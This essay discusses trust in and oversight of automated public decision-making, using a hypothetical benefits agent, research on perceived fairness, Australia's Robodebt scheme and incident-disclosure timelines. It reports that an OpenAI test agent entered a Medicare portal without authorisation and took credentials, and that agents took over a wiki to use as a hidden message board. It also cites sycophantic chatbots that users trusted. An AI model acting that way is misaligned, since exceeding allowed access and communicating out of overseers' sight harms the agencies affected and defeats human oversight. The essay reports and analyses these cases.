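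When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent did. A second experiment tested how much control people needed:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting participants adjust predictions by two percentiles does little to correct a model that is wrong by 17.5, but it raised use of the model almost as much as allowing an adjustment five times as large. In the first experiment this helped the participants, because the model predicted better than most of them. If the model had been faulty, allowing the same small adjustment would have led more people into error.

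The benefits office could learn the wrong lesson from this experiment and add a box to the form that lets claimants "comment on the agent's assessment", which might make them more willing to accept the agent even if nobody read the comments. The experiment doesn't show that the box would have this effect, because the participants controlled their own forecasts, whereas claimants would be watching someone else use the control. But *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) suggests that it could, since participants in that study were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings did anything.

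### Whether a human role makes decisions seem fairer

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people in Germany read about and rated different ways of setting the EU's budget. They rated a process run by AI alone as the least legitimate. When AI made proposals and politicians decided, they rated the procedure and its results about as highly as those of the existing process, in which politicians work without AI, but they considered the existing process more democratic.

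In that experiment, politicians made all the final decisions. The benefits agent decides most claims by itself, and an overseer who could pause it might reassure claimants less than a caseworker who had read their forms.

People may care more about review after the decision. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a quick review by a person, with a chance to take part, and rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity and the hope of a better result.

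*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment in which nearly 600 online workers rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of being told that the algorithm was biased against particular groups. If an AI agent that decides benefits claims began to grant money to ineligible households, its satisfaction scores would probably rise.

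Research on chatbots shows a similar gap between users' trust and the quality of the system. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite an analysis of real conversations in which users rated exchanges favourably even as their beliefs or actions became less realistic. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people felt about equally in control whether they blocked 40 or 60 per cent of its unrequested actions.

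None of these studies measured whether people trust a well-supervised public agent more than a badly supervised one. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the quality and the appearance of supervision, then compare trust with the agent's error rate. Until someone does, an office can't treat high trust as proof that its supervision works. Green's worry that oversight legitimises flawed systems remains plausible for the same reason.

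### Robodebt: objections that did not stop a scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an automated system can do harm when the people it affects can't stop it. The scheme raised debts against people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It used ordinary software, not AI, and made a mistake much like the benefits agent's misreading of yearly pay.

Australian welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals, which the software spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would divide the yearly total of A$26,000 into A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights, so the claimant would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

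*Robodebt*, published by the Greens, an Australian political party, reports A$1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people, with notices peaking at 20,000 a week in 2017. The preface to the official inquiry's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

Statistical monitoring for drift would not have caught this, because the software did what its designers intended from the start. The government could have ended the scheme whenever it chose. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the inquiry found the proposal to Cabinet misleading. The proposal did not disclose the plan to use income averaging or the legal obstacles.

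Robodebt drew objections early and often. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme ran until 2019 despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

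A successful appeal, like an override, corrects only one decision, so hundreds of people can win their cases without protecting anyone else. The benefits office could use appeals to trigger an interruption by counting how many cite each ground. If one in four wrongly refused households appeals, the misread pay records would lead to about 100 appeals a day that dispute the income figure. The office could require the overseer to pause the agent after, say, 50 such appeals in a day. It would have to count appeals as they arrive, because rulings could take months.

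A right of appeal is much less useful to people who can't see what to dispute. Many people who received Robodebt letters were in no position to appeal. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters gave no basis for the debt, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong.

Redress came late, and refunds could not undo the years people had spent believing they owed the money. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), recounts in its overview of the inquiry that in 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and apologised. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

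### What changed after the inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the agency that administers welfare payments, design its policies mainly around the people they serve. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. It wanted people to know when the government used automation and to have a clear path to a review. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission also recommended plain-language explanations, a body to monitor automated decisions, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms behind them.

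iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider a legal framework and an auditing body. In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily was still proposing such a framework, under which people would learn when an automated program had made a decision about them and receive an explanation.

The piece argues that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can accept it. That is sensible, but understanding the reasons can also lead people to reject the decision. An honest Robodebt letter would have explained that the agency had divided the recipient's yearly income by 26 and assumed the result was their actual income each fortnight. Many recipients would have seen the mistake at once, and the scheme might have lost public support within weeks.

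Services Australia now publishes an *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, which it promises to review at least once a year. In it, the agency commits to using automation fairly, safely and legally. By O'Neill's standard, a commitment like this helps people only if they can compare it with evidence of what the agency does.

### The Medicare breach: who learned of it, and when

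Services Australia was also the victim of an AI incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the agent was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It was an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so this was not a failure of a deployed system. The case is relevant here because news of it spread slowly.

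Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government gave to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
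| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to the public the following week. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, and better monitoring might have shortened that part. OpenAI chose to let 29 days pass between its record and its email, almost twice the 15 days that the EU AI Act generally allows for reporting serious incidents, though that rule covers high-risk systems and would not have applied. The Australian government accounted for the last nine days of the delay.

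OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had learned it was better to notify people even with partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

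Early notices may need correcting. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the model had taken login credentials from the portal. This is a reason to label early findings as provisional and publish corrections, but only a weak reason to delay notices, since OpenAI's email was incomplete even after a month.

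Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports another delay besides the one in the Medicare case. OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents took over a wiki and used it as a message board. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### Apologies, reassurance and evidence

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to "rebuild trust". According to Stanciuc, it offered a taskforce of independent local experts and credits from a US$1 billion cyber-defence fund for Australian governments and businesses. It also said that its models had taken no records about individual patients or crimes from any agency. If that is right, few individuals have a loss to recover. But the Australian public never chose to deal with this agent and could not have checked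 OpenAI's statement.

The government also asked for trust before it had supplied the evidence. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations from its own review but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying Australians should feel "an enormous sense of confidence" in the agencies that oversee cybersecurity.

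The review's findings are more mixed. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel events like this one. Australians who read only Marles's statement would have been more confident than the review justified.

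The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits, and the government plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that don't report quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A deadline would help only after a company has noticed an incident, so it could have removed much of the 29-day wait but not the first 54 days. The rules would also need to name a recipient who reads the reports, since OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours.

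### What a claimant would need to see

A claimant can't inspect the benefits agent, but she can judge some things about it if the office gives her the right information.

| What she sees | What she can judge |
|---|---|
| A letter that says the agent decided, and gives the rule, the figures and their source | Whether the decision rests on a wrong fact |
| The contact details of a caseworker who can change the decision, and a deadline for the answer | Whether she can get a mistake corrected before the rent is due |
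| Monthly error rates for the agent and for caseworkers, with the number of decisions checked | How often the agent is wrong, and whether a person would do better |
| The same rates for different kinds of claim | Whether the agent is reliable for someone in her situation |
| A record of each pause, with its cause, the detection delay and the checks before restarting | Whether the overseer acts when something goes wrong |
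| A notice if a known fault may have affected her claim | Whether the office repairs its mistakes without waiting for an appeal |

The letter to the claimant probably offers the most benefit for the least money. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a research centre on technology and law, told the Robodebt inquiry that automated decisions should be traceable, so that anyone can see which rules were applied to which facts and evidence. In the case of the misread pay records, a letter that gives only "income above the limit" as the reason leaves the claimant nothing to check. If it lists "monthly income: €24,000, from the tax authority", she can see that the office has treated her yearly pay as monthly, because she knows what she earns and the agent and the overseer do not. The fault affects 400 households a day, so if one in ten telephones, the office gets 40 calls a day about the same mistake.

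An appeal also has to be quick enough to help. The office could make interim payments during the review, but if 80 households appealed on a normal day and each received €500, it would pay out €40,000 a day and struggle to recover the money from those it had correctly refused. It could limit interim payments to people about to lose their homes, or to claimants who dispute a specific figure.

The office should look for affected households rather than rely on appeals alone. If the fault runs for three working days and one in four of the 1,200 households appeals, the other 900 get nothing unless the office finds them. Staff can do this by searching the log for every decision that used a yearly pay figure. They could then correct the decisions, pay what the office owes and write to each household to explain what happened.

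The published error rates are harder for a claimant to assess. She can't repeat the audits, and the office has reason to be lenient when it audits its own decisions. An outside auditor could draw the sample and recheck some of the decisions, and a tenants' advice group could help choose which kinds of claim to report separately. The claimant would then have to trust the auditor instead of the office, which is an improvement only if the auditor doesn't depend on the office for future business.

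Some details should stay private. Publishing the exact fraud checks would help people evade them, and an error rate for a group of six claimants could reveal who they are. The office can publish results without its detection rules, and combine small groups or report on them less often.

Publishing all this might lower trust in the agent, at least at first, and for some claimants that would be justified. If the figures showed that the agent wrongly refused one in ten claims from people under legal guardianship, those claimants and their guardians would have good reason to distrust it and ask for a caseworker.
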